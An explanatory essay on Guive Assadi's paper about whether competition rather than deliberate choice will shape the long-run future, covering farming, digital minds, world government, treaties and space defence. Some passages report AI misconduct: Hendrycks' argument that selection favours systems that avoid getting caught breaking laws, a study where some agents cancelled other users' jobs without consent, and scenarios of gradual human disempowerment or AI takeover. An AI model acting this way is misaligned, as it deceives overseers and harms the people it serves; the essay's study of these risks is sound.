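# Guive Assadi's "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?": competition or deliberate choice in the long-run future

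## What is an evolutionary future, and why might one come about?

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) is a paper by Guive Assadi on whether anyone will decide the long-run course of civilisation or competition will determine it. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition between actors drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He argues that nobody should rule out such a future unless they are very confident that there will be a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or conditions in which defence is so easy that communities can ignore their rivals. He does not predict that an evolutionary future will come about.

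Assadi, who trained as a historian, wrote the paper as a research scholar at the Center for the Governance of AI, which was then in Oxford and is named on the title page. The text's only link to the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre, is a line thanking its seminar participants, though some descriptions call the paper one of the institute's working papers. It has been on the open philosophy archive PhilArchive since 13 June 2023. Assadi has since become chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an article on the long-run future that he wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill.

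### Shared pastures and unchosen worlds

The argument starts from a collective action problem, in which each actor gains from an act whose harms fall partly on the group, so all end up worse off than if they had agreed to refrain. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains the problem with the standard example of a shared pasture.

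To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose a hundred herders share a field. An extra cow earns its owner 100 coins but destroys 200 coins' worth of grass, a loss that all hundred share equally. The owner therefore gains 100 coins and loses only 2. If every herder adds a cow, each gains 100 coins and loses 200. One herder's restraint doesn't solve the problem, because a herder who holds back while the other ninety-nine go ahead loses 198 coins and gains nothing. In general, with *n* herders, a private benefit *b* and a total cost *c*, adding a cow is profitable for its owner whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, and it harms the group whenever *b* is less than *c*. As the group grows, *c*/*n* falls, so a wider range of harmful acts becomes profitable.

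Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe the same problem at a global scale. Actors who cannot cooperate must spend part of their resources on military and economic competitiveness, or lose out to those who do, which leaves them less for building the world they want. Over long periods, states, firms and ways of life that compete badly also shrink or disappear, and the practices of the winners spread. The pasture example leaves this out, because its herders stay the same people throughout.

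Assadi's test for an evolutionary future compares the world's actual course with the one the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided deliberately before the competition began. The difference must be large and lasting.

A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future if it lies within the dominant actors' bargaining range, the set of deals each would accept over no deal. A chosen future can also include competition that a society sets up on purpose, such as markets where firms compete for customers and elections where politicians compete for votes. A dictator's future is a chosen one too, however grim, because "humanity" here means whoever has the power to choose. Assadi reserves the term "evolutionary future" for worlds in which civilisation survives and uncontrolled competition continues, which excludes extinction even though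 arms races could well cause it.

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, since competition might happen to produce something excellent. The test is what people would have wanted beforehand, because almost any world would pass if its own inhabitants were the judges. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he expects future agents to find their arrangements reasonable whatever they are, because many systems run better when the participants prefer them that way. Choosing a future would also require knowing a great deal about what an action now will mean in the very distant future. Assadi doubts that people have such knowledge or ever will, but he leaves this problem out of the paper and concentrates on coordination.

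### Did anyone choose farming?

The paper's main historical case is the spread of agriculture. Farming produces more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so it supports more people. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers could move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet on Assadi's reading of the research, early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it.

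On the spread of farming, Assadi cites a 1991 genetic study by Sokal, Oden and Wilson. It supported "demic diffusion" in Europe, meaning that farming spread largely because farmers had more children and moved, rather than because foragers copied them. Genomes from ancient skeletons have since supported this much more strongly. They show that Europe's first farmers descended mainly from people from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and mixed with local foragers over the following millennia. This is strong evidence of migration and unequal population growth, but weaker evidence of conquest, because ancestry alone cannot show whether a given band of foragers fled, starved or married in. Europe is also only one region, and the people who first domesticated crops had no farming neighbours pushing them into it.

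Assadi's evidence on health comes from Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009). The example depends on the distinction in Lambert's title, *Health versus Fitness*, because a population can grow while its average member gets sicker. Skeletal evidence of illness has to be interpreted with some care, since a person usually has to live with a disease for a while before it marks the bones, and conditions surely differed from place to place. The literature can reasonably be read as showing a general decline in health, but it does not establish that every farming community lived worse than every foraging one.

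The phrase "no one chose it" combines two claims. It is close to certain that no one decided the whole world would farm, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent, let alone the world, though individual families may well have chosen to plant for sensible reasons. The claim that most people would have refused a farming world if offered the choice is less certain. It is an inference from the health evidence and from what farming later brought, such as slavery and epidemic disease. Assadi acknowledges this on Hear This Idea, noting that there are no memoirs from the period by people explaining that they did not want to become farmers.

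Assadi also allows that the example could be wrong and that farming could have been the better life. Even then, he says, no one would have chosen the process, and he is mainly interested in whether choice is possible at all. This standard is looser than the paper's definition of an evolutionary future, which excludes a world that people would have chosen anyway. Farming probably meets the paper's definition and almost certainly meets the looser standard. In either case, the example shows at least that competition can change how almost everyone lives without anyone deciding that it should.

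### Two routes to a lasting result

Industry later transformed farming societies, so agriculture did not permanently determine how people live. Competition can determine the long-run future only if its effects last, and Assadi describes two ways they could.

One possibility is a stable equilibrium. New technology keeps changing which practices are advantageous, and every large change gives those that lost out before another chance. If invention eventually stops, the set of practices that wins at that final level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely.

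Competition can also lead to an evolutionary future by changing what actors want, or by replacing them with actors who want something else. A later generation might then halt the competition and choose its future deliberately, but competition would already have shaped the values behind that choice. Assadi describes a possible example in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode mainly about AI risk. He says hunter-gatherer bands expect a good hunter to share the kill, and they respond to refusal with ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Most modern societies regard keeping what one has earned as a right. If property norms spread because the societies that held them grew richer and stronger, then competition has already changed one part of ordinary morality, and few people now would vote to change it back. Assadi tells the story for a different purpose,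 and that causal claim would need its own evidence.

His main examples are set in the future. Digital minds are minds that run on computers, either copied from human brains or built as AI. If they come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, selection would speed up enormously, because their owners, or the minds themselves, could copy them at will and edit them directly. Suppose one kind of digital worker earns enough to double its numbers every month, while another kind, which spends a little of its time on music, grows by only 90 per cent a month. If both kinds start with equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by about 169 to 1 after a hundred months, even if nobody dislikes music.

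Traits would spread if they made a mind better at its job or more likely to be copied. Assadi mentions a greater ability to focus, stronger commitment to work, and either more joy in work or more fear of underperforming. Selection on output alone does not distinguish between joy and fear, though the difference would matter greatly to the minds themselves. He compares traits that are no longer useful to the feet that the ancestors of whales lost. In the most extreme version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience altogether because it contributes nothing to economic performance. Whether minds could perform as well without consciousness is unknown. The general mechanism requires only that minds differ, that copying preserves their differences, and that a mind's traits are linked to how often it is copied.

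Selection could also operate among settlers spreading out from Earth into space. Because nothing travels faster than light, latecomers cannot easily overtake earlier ships, and the first group to reach a region may hold it for a very long time. Settlers who use some of a region's resources to build cities or make art send out their next ships later than settlers who turn everything into more ships. With each step outwards, the fastest expanders make up a larger share of the frontier. Over a long enough period, Assadi suggests, agents whose main goal is to reproduce and claim more space might dominate the universe, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. The scenario requires a real trade-off between expanding and pursuing other goals. If pursuing other goals barely slowed settlers down, selection against those goals would be weak.

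### The dream time objection

Modern life seems to offer little support for this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. They give up energy and accept the medical costs of pollution, yet no rival has conquered them as a result. People choose not to have children, and governments ban forms of genetic engineering. Some political constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi grants that choice and imitation may well explain more of the present world than selection does, but he argues that the conditions behind this may be temporary.

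The first of those conditions is wealth. Hanson calls the present the "dream time" because economic growth has outrun population growth and left people rich enough to hold beliefs and pursue aims that do nothing for their survival. Assadi tells Hear This Idea that his opinion about a rebellion in Russia has very little to do with his evolutionary fitness, whereas a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will not last long. Income per head rises only while output grows faster than population, and output cannot grow for ever. For most tasks the laws of nature probably allow some best method, and improvements must slow as technology approaches it. Sustained growth would also require enormous output, since an economy growing by just 1 per cent a year would be more than 10^43 times its original size after 10,000 years. Once output levels off, any further population growth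 pushes income per head back down towards subsistence. Most people lived in this Malthusian condition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, before the industrial revolution.

In that argument, the limit to growth is more secure than the assumption that population will keep rising, because people who see poverty coming might have fewer children. One reply is that natural selection favours fertility almost by definition, so small groups with many children, such as the Amish, must eventually become the majority. Assadi does not rely on this reply. He calls the question "open and debatable" and recommends a 2022 research note on the other side, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues. High fertility in one generation does not guarantee long-term growth if enough of the children leave the group or want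 smaller families than their parents did. Digital minds would avoid this problem, because software can be copied without broad agreement to have large families, but the argument would then depend on a technology that does not exist in the required form.

A return to subsistence would not necessarily mean misery. Subsistence describes income and population, and how life feels at that level depends on what the inhabitants are like. A digital worker that earns only its running costs lives at subsistence whether it loves its job or works in terror. Assadi notes that futurist writers disagree about the quality of life in such worlds and leaves the question to later research.

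The second condition is the speed of technological change. Technology now changes before the practices best suited to it can spread everywhere and displace the rest, which biologists would call a selective sweep, and the new technology favors other practices. Slower change would give selection time to finish. Restrictions on nuclear power, for example, may survive today because the disadvantage they create is small and has had only a few decades to accumulate. It is unknown whether that disadvantage would prove fatal over ten thousand years of unchanging technology, and a sufficiently rich country might continue to bear it.

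Both replies concern the very long run. Assadi considers near-term Malthusian predictions, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's, egregiously wrong. He told Hear This Idea that treating the modern world as Malthusian had done great harm, for instance through China's one-child policy.

### The same pressures, sooner

Some writing on AI describes pressures that would require neither a return to subsistence nor an end to invention. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Darwinian reasoning to AI systems. He argues that companies and militaries will adopt whichever systems work best, copy the successful designs and drop the others, which amounts to selection whether or not anyone intends it. Software generations can be so short that millions or billions of them might fit into one human lifetime. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options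 than one told not to break it, and Hendrycks expects the first to win more often.

That last step is weaker than the rest, because buyers do much of the selecting and a company has strong reason to avoid an agent that deceives it. Competition would more reliably favour systems that serve their owners at other people's expense, which is worrying but is not indifference to all humans. Hendrycks also goes further than Assadi by arguing that the direction of selection is bad.

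The fullest account of a nearer evolutionary future is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over civilisation without any AI system plotting to take it. On this account, economies and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and spend, but largely because these institutions cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades. Oil states are a partial precedent, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

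Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind firms that hand decisions to machines, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning risks falling behind other states. Foragers lost ground to farmers in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to culture, treating ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Practices that ruined their human hosts have so far tended to die out with them, but that limit no longer holds once AI systems can create and transmit culture among themselves. In this scenario, managers, ministers and users each make defensible choices that together produce a world few of them wanted.

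Assadi has come to expect part of this, telling AXRP in 2026 that AIs will control most property in the future "kind of regardless of what we do", unless people never build them, because AIs will earn higher wages than humans and invest the proceeds. He is much less gloomy about what follows, because he thinks humans could live off their assets and AIs that expect to become obsolete themselves would hesitate to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if human property were secure, AI demand could push up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities in a booming economy. The disagreement is largely about whether human wealth would grow as fast as those prices.

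Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the slide would go so smoothly, objecting that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their position eroding organise, strike, vote and sometimes fight, and different countries may go different ways. The objection also exposes a weakness in the farming analogy, since people today can read about the trend as foragers could not. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this and reply that companies which profit from automation will use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion, making resistance harder as it becomes more necessary. Jedlička is surely right that conflict would change the course of events. But a country that votes to keep humans in charge still has to live beside countries that did not, and its decision will last only if it can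 bind those rivals or safely ignore them.

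## What could keep competition from deciding the future?

Any one of three conditions in Assadi's paper could in principle keep competition from deciding the future, though none guarantees it. The first is world government, where a country binds its rivals by ruling them. The second is strong multilateral coordination, where it binds them through an agreement that holds. The third is strong defensive advantage, where it can ignore them because they are unable to hurt it.

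### World government

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly over all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space, and could forbid harmful practices that competition would otherwise spread. On Hear This Idea, Assadi imagines a government that allots property in space and takes it back from settlers who don't pay their taxes, so that territory no longer goes to whoever will sacrifice the most to get it. The government would have to be able to police space, and Assadi admits to having little insight into how it would do so.

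Long-run trends can support either hope or scepticism about a world state. Single cells gave rise to animals, and some animals formed societies. Humans went from bands of relatives to cities, empires and an integrated world economy, so a world state can look like the next step. But no state has ever ruled the world, and even a very durable one might not last long enough. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that collapsed after a million would have ruled for a thousandth of that time.

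Governments might create a world state voluntarily by gradually handing over power. Today's global bodies mostly lack the power to enforce their rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building bombs in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it can't make them stop. Assadi's precedent for peaceful centralisation is the United States, which replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a federal constitution and greatly expanded federal regulation in the 1930s. Between those changes, however, the country fought a civil war that settled whether states could leave. The push for a world state could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether a single state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Byzantine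 and Persian empires and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

Conquest is the other route. By Assadi's rough figures, the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Britain acquired the largest empire in history. The United States and China each have about 15 per cent now, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take one of them to 95 per cent. That would be a much bigger jump, since it requires output to multiply by about 108 relative to everyone else's, while Britain's multiplied by about 17. A repeat of Britain's performance would end at around 76 per cent.

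AI might produce the larger jump if it automated nearly all work, including AI research, because growth would no longer depend on the supply of workers. The leader would also need its rivals to stay behind long enough. If several countries accelerated at nearly the same time, the balance between them might hardly change.

Wealth doesn't translate directly into power. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul could do so much damage that the South doesn't want a war. A reliable missile shield would remove much of that protection. If only one nuclear power had such a shield, it might be able to conquer the world without first becoming much richer than everyone else.

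A world government would then have to last, and Hanson doubts that it would keep working well. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares systems that keep improving with systems that decay. Large software projects accumulate so many internal dependencies that they become too expensive to change, and their owners eventually start over. Legal codes also become tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Ecosystems and competitive industries keep innovating, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it, and its officials would be freer to suppress dissent and fight over the spoils.

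Hanson poses this as a question and asks whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough. His analogies are mixed, since he also notes that firms don't seem more likely to die as they age. He later added a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which does support the idea that states become more fragile with age. But premodern states generally had rivals, so their history isn't conclusive evidence of how a state without rivals would age. Assadi suggests that advanced AI could counter one source of decay. A government could entrust its goals to systems that don't die and restore an earlier copy if those goals drifted, though the same stability would make a tyranny harder to remove.

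### Agreement without a ruler

In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only a state could save a shared pasture, either by managing the land directly or by enforcing private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users often manage shared resources without either. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered sites, spaced so that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one site each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The rota needed no inspectors because anyone who cheated would be fishing at a site that another fisher expected to use that day.

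Alanya was small, cheating was easy to see, and the fishers lived in a country with courts and police. Countries have sometimes cooperated without those advantages. They restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and fewer of them have built nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. Preventing an evolutionary future would require agreements about much more valuable things, such as who may settle space or what kinds of digital minds people may create.

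Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why even sensible leaders can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would inflict losses worth 10 on each side. War is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70, such as a 60–40 split.

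Asymmetric information can prevent a peaceful settlement. If the weaker country has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent, it values war at 55. The stronger country still wants at least 50, so no division of a territory worth 100 would satisfy both. The weaker country could reveal its weapons, but its opponent might then find a way to counter them. Announcing that it has secret weapons without revealing them won't be convincing, because a bluffing government would do the same.

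A commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the 60–40 split gives the stronger country resources that raise its chance of winning a later war to 75 per cent. It can then demand up to 85 of the 100, since the weaker country would expect only 15 from fighting. Fighting now is worth 30 to the weaker country, so that is its better option unless the stronger country can commit to not demanding more later. A treaty against a profitable but unwanted technology has the same problem if a country that cheats for a few years can become too strong to punish.

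Technology might ease both problems. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government might one day use something like it to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without giving away where its submarines are. Someone would still have to confirm that the data behind the proof described real submarines.

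To solve commitment problems, Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty place large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit by breaking it. The deposit has to be worth more than a country could gain by cheating, which is plausible for an emissions target but much less so when the reward is lasting control of the future. The countries would also need a custodian that none of them could rob. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design.

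The 2015 Underhanded C Contest is a warning about that last requirement. Entrants write C programs that look harmless to expert readers but contain a hidden trick. That year's task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was to write a program for a disarmament inspection. The program had to compare measurements of a supposed warhead with those of a trusted object and report only whether they matched. The winning entry secretly changed how much data the program compared, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does might have blocked the trick, though the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

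Current agreements on AI do more to encourage information sharing than to bind their signatories. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, to publishing the non-sensitive results and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text contains no penalty for breaking these promises and leaves oversight to national authorities.

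The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, and has nine companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. Stanciuc also notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. Without the United States and China, two of the strongest competitors, the Paris Call is far from strong multilateral coordination.

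Coordination would be easier if people had less to gain by fighting. Suppose each doubling of income above subsistence adds one unit to a person's satisfaction, and death counts as zero. Someone at four times subsistence has two units, and would risk death to double their income only if the chance of success were above two-thirds. At about a thousand times subsistence, the same person has ten units and would need a chance above 91 per cent. Wealth therefore makes compromise more attractive, as long as decision-makers' satisfaction grows in this way. Assadi points out that this is a contingent fact about human psychology and may change. It would no longer hold if decision-makers became like the settlers in his example, who always want more space, and a return to subsistence would remove the wealth itself.

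Moral views might also converge. Many political opponents may want similar things and disagree about what works, in which case better social science would bring them closer. If there are objective moral facts, future people might discover them as they discover facts in physics. Even if there are none, people who reflected carefully on their values might reach the same conclusions, though different starting points or methods of reflection could lead them to different ones. All three possibilities depend on people acting on what they learn, and two governments that agree about what a good future looks like can still each want to be in charge of it.

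### Would advanced AIs coordinate better?

Some writers on AI expect sufficiently advanced systems to overcome nearly all of these obstacles. Such systems could reveal their intentions by showing one another their code, and could rewrite themselves so that they had to keep a promise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, even if people tried to play them against each other. Anyone confident of this has good reason to think an evolutionary future unlikely.

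Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that transparency will win out over deception. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us, so showing it to a rival would prove little. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since being trustworthy is useful, but technology could also make deception easier.

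AI agents now work together well enough to test part of this. Large teams with a common goal can achieve a great deal, and one produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in September 2026. Agents working for different people are closer to the case that concerns Assadi. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, and ran most scenarios 20 times under each arrangement.

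In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their code merged before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's appointment. The table gives results for two Claude models when agents on a team could message each other. Scores for the computing and code tasks are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic scores are the rates at which urgent patients got a timely appointment and displaced patients got a new one.

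| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent responsible for the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context (the text it was working from).

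As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes considerate agents will prevail. Communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent).

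Fairly simple changes often closed the gap. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator. The smaller computing teams also beat their coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. Blocking a purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 per cent of the Opus 5 group orders that had previously failed. These results suggest that much of the trouble comes from poor habits that designers can correct, though Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to appoint a lead when agents meet by chance. A lead agent is a small version of Assadi's world government, while a rule built into a shared booking system is closer to the rota at Alanya.

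Other studies have found similar weaknesses even among agents with a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which coordination reduced accuracy on sequential tasks across 260 controlled set-ups. In the experiments in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams tended to average expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams did so more. Averaging hurt performance but made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

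None of this refutes the prediction about much more advanced systems. That prediction depends on agents being able to inspect one another's code and bind themselves to a promise, which the agents in *Worse Together* couldn't do. But those agents could do each user's task alone, and reasonable compromises were available, so skill at individual tasks evidently doesn't guarantee skill at coordination.

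### Places that rivals cannot reach

A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary. If five countries had no way of attacking one another, each could ban whatever it liked without worrying about falling behind. Assadi's historical example is the hunter-gatherers of remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean. The sea protected them for a long time because farmers lacked the ships to reach these islands, but that protection ended when navigation improved. The Andamanese who still live in isolation, on North Sentinel Island, now depend on the Indian government's decision to keep outsiders away.

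The expansion of the universe might eventually limit competition, because in tens of billions of years it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing leaving one can ever reach another. By then, competition may already have determined who holds each group and what they value. Communities that wanted to wait for this separation would have to compete successfully until it happened, and give up present consumption for benefits in the very distant future. Even after the separation, rivals within a single group could keep competing.

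Writers disagree about whether space favours defenders before then. In *Colder Wars*, Gwern Branwen (2009) argues that it favours attackers. A planet can't hide or retreat, and an enemy could strike it from almost any direction by diverting an asteroid. The victim might not see the object in time or know who had sent it. During the Cold War, each side held back partly because the other could identify an attacker and retaliate. Without that threat, Branwen concludes, pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

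80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global problems, argues the opposite for civilisations large enough to fill a galaxy. Earth is an easy target because its orbit is predictable, but a civilisation that spreads out and moves at random is extremely hard to hit. An attacker can widen a laser beam to cover more space, but it soon becomes too weak to do serious damage.

Capturing territory is harder still. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invading fleet has to slow down when it arrives and can't count on finding equipment there to help, so it must carry its braking fuel all the way. The fuel required rises exponentially with speed. Even if a launcher at home provides all the initial acceleration, a ship that travels at half the speed of light and expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light must set out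 with about 240 tonnes for each tonne that stops at the destination.

Both sides could be right about different stages of history. A civilisation confined to a few known planets would be exposed to the attacks that Branwen describes, but it might be very secure once it had scattered across a galaxy. Much would depend on whether attackers could stay anonymous. Janne Korhonen, whose 2013 argument Nautilus describes, thinks interstellar attacks are unlikely, partly because neighbouring civilisations might notice the aggression and join the fight.

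Even perfect protection from invasion would leave some competition in place. Settlers could still race for unclaimed territory, and ideas could still spread across secure borders. A secure community would also need a way to restrain rivalry among its members, or competition could reshape it from within.

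## How likely is an unchosen future, and does the probability argument hold?

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, then its probability is at least the probability that all three will be missing. Assadi writes this as a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government or strong coordination)

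The probabilities are conditional because the conditions affect one another, which multiplying three separate guesses would ignore. Mistrust deep enough to prevent a world government would probably make treaties fail too, so strong coordination is less likely in a divided world. Strong defences also make conquest harder, so defence is more likely to be easy in a world that nobody has united.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance that strong coordination will then be missing too, and a 30 per cent chance that defence won't help either. The lower bound on the chance of an unchosen future is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Assadi told Hear This Idea that his own numbers gave "something like one tenth", though he didn't say what they were and called the multiplication "kind of goofy".

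The podcast's host, Fin Moorhouse, had expected a higher figure, since an unchosen future can look like the default. Assadi replied that people who see it that way probably expect a world government to form and then mess up, a view he finds plausible. The product leaves out every case in which a world government forms but fails to control competition. Such a government might tolerate competition it could have stopped, form too late or collapse. It also has to restrain its own officials, and Moorhouse mentions Ostrom's question of who enforces the rules on the enforcers. In the example, the chance that at least one condition holds is 89.5 per cent. If competition won anyway in a fifth of those cases, that would add 17.9 percentage points, bringing the total probability of an unchosen future to about 28 per cent.

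All of this assumes that civilisation survives and that uncontrolled AI does not take over. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by the chance that neither disaster happens first, so a 20 per cent risk of either lowers 0.105 to 0.084. The correction is a little rough for AI, because if many AI systems took over and then competed with one another, the result would look very much like the digital-minds version of an evolutionary future.

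To get the lower bound down to 1 per cent, someone has to be 99 per cent confident that at least one condition will hold. No single condition has to be nearly certain. Confidence of about 78 per cent at each step is enough, because 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.01. The later steps are harder than they look, because the person must be 78 per cent confident of strong coordination in a world that has already failed to unite, and equally confident of strong defence in a world where coordination has failed as well. Even then, 1 per cent is only the lower bound, and the actual probability could be much higher.

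### How much depends on the word "strong"?

Assadi writes that it is "difficult to see" how a world without any of the conditions could avoid an evolutionary future. This is nearly true by definition if strong coordination means coordination good enough to stop unwanted competition, and strong defensive advantage means that communities can safely ignore their rivals. That makes the premise very safe, but the argument then depends on estimates of how likely the conditions are, which are hard to make. Counting treaties won't help much when nobody knows how good they would have to be.

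Strong coordination could instead mean something easier to recognise, such as every major power signing a treaty with inspections. Its probability would be easier to estimate, but the premise might be false, because patchy treaties, fairly good defences and weak selection could together prevent much change even if none was enough alone. When Moorhouse raised combinations of the conditions, Assadi said he hadn't really thought about them.

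Uncontrolled competition could also happen to produce a world that people would have chosen, and such a world wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a reason to think this would take less luck than it seems. He argues that competition produced human kindness, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who fight one another, and affection, loyalty and anger at cheats help hold those groups together.

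Millidge suggests that competing AIs might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, met repeatedly, remembered how others behaved and gained from trade. He also says this could fail if one AI became far stronger than the others, or if AIs could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them and so never needed a general rule against it. Even if the conditions held, they would mainly reward kindness to partners who can return it, and people choosing a future would probably want some protection for those who can't. A one-in-ten chance of a lucky match would lower the bound only from 0.105 to 0.0945, so the chance would have to be much higher to weaken the argument seriously.

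The length of time considered is another problem for the argument. Moorhouse asked about a civilisation that falls into an evolutionary future for a few centuries and then finds a way out. Assadi agreed that anyone who multiplies the probabilities should stipulate that the outcome is irreversible. But the longer the period, the harder it is to believe that no world government will ever form. If the chance of one forming were 1 per cent in each century, the probability of never having one would be about 37 per cent over 10,000 years and only 0.004 per cent over 100,000, and the lower bound would shrink accordingly.

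For the argument to hold, "no world government" has to mean that none forms before competition has determined the outcome. Nobody knows how long that would take. A figure like 70 per cent is easy to defend if it takes a few centuries, but if it takes a million years, most of the danger comes from governments that form and then fail, which isn't included in the product.

### Could values wait until the competition is over?

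Another challenge is that good values might survive even if nobody stops the competition. Carl Shulman argued this for space settlement in 2012, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a more general case in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first group spends its resources on happiness straight away, the second will outgrow it. But the first group can foresee this and gather resources just as aggressively as its rival, leaving happiness for later, and until then selection favors neither group.

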